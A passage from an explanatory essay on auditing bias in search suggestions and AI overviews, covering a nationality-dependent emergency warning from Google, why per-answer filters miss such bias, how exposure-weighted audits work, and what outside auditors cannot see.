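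Those filters would probably have missed the problem, because they check for insults, hateful claims and sexual content, and "call your local emergency services" is none of these. It is good advice for someone in danger, but giving it for an Algerian and not for an Italian was prejudiced. A filter that checked one answer at a time would have passed both, just as it would pass "him" for an investor.

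Google could have copied the blunter method and shown no overview for any query that names a nationality. In autocomplete, users lose little from this because they can finish typing the question. But someone who types "I'm alone with a French exchange student and he can't breathe" needs the emergency number, and a rule written to prevent embarrassing suggestions would hide it. Conversely, if Google's account is right, a flag meant to protect people in danger became an insult when it was combined with a nationality.

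A company can still use the audit method before launching a feature, by running the same sentence with hundreds of nationalities, religions and professions, repeating each version several times, and comparing how often a warning appears. Google needed no new technology for this, since Choenni and colleagues had used almost the same procedure five years earlier. But the company would still have to think of testing "I'm alone with", and nobody seems to have done so before a Reddit user typed it.

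### What audits cannot see

Google often objects that outside tests don't resemble real use. In July 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, called Google's AI search features an "unacceptable risk" for children. Google replied that the report had used "ambiguous and contrived queries", according to McNeal (2026), in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*. The objection applies to most audits of suggestions too, because auditors choose prefixes that are likely to cause trouble. How often users see a problematic suggestion depends on how many people type each prefix:

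exposures = sum over prefixes of (times people type the prefix × chance that it shows a problematic suggestion)

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prefixes and finds a problem with 100 of them. If those 100 prefixes account for only 50 of every million searches, at most 0.005% of searches are affected. The audit's 10% rate would be correct for the prefixes tested, but it would greatly overstate the risk for an ordinary user.

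This criticism is fair, and Google is unusually well placed to answer it because it knows how often people type each prefix and could publish the numbers. Auditors can partly address it by choosing realistic queries, as the ADM+S Centre did when it took examples from online forums and Google Trends. Even so, an average over all users can hide a serious problem for a few. People may search for their own nationality or religion much more often than others do, and insulting suggestions about those groups hurt them most.

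Auditors also can't see the query log, so they can't tell whether a suggestion appeared because thousands of people sincerely searched for it or because a company paid for the searches. Kayser-Bril reports that some firms hire workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to search for chosen phrases and so push down unwelcome suggestions.

Personalised suggestions are also hard to audit. Liu and colleagues got the same suggestions from Baidu through connections in China, Italy and Singapore, which shows that location made no difference to an anonymous user, but not what Baidu suggests to someone with years of search history. Removing all personal history makes an audit repeatable, but the results may match what few real people see. Volunteers could send in their own lists, though these would reveal a good deal about them. Email and keyboard suggestions are even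 harder to audit because they depend on private messages and there is no public box for an auditor to type into.

The filter is the hardest part to judge from outside, because auditors see only the suggestions it lets through. Suppose two search engines each show five insulting suggestions in an audit. One started with 500 insulting candidates and its filter blocked 495 of them, or 99%, while the other started with five and blocked none. The first may also have blocked 2,000 harmless suggestions without users knowing. Both engines get the same score, and auditors would need the lists from before filtering to tell them apart.
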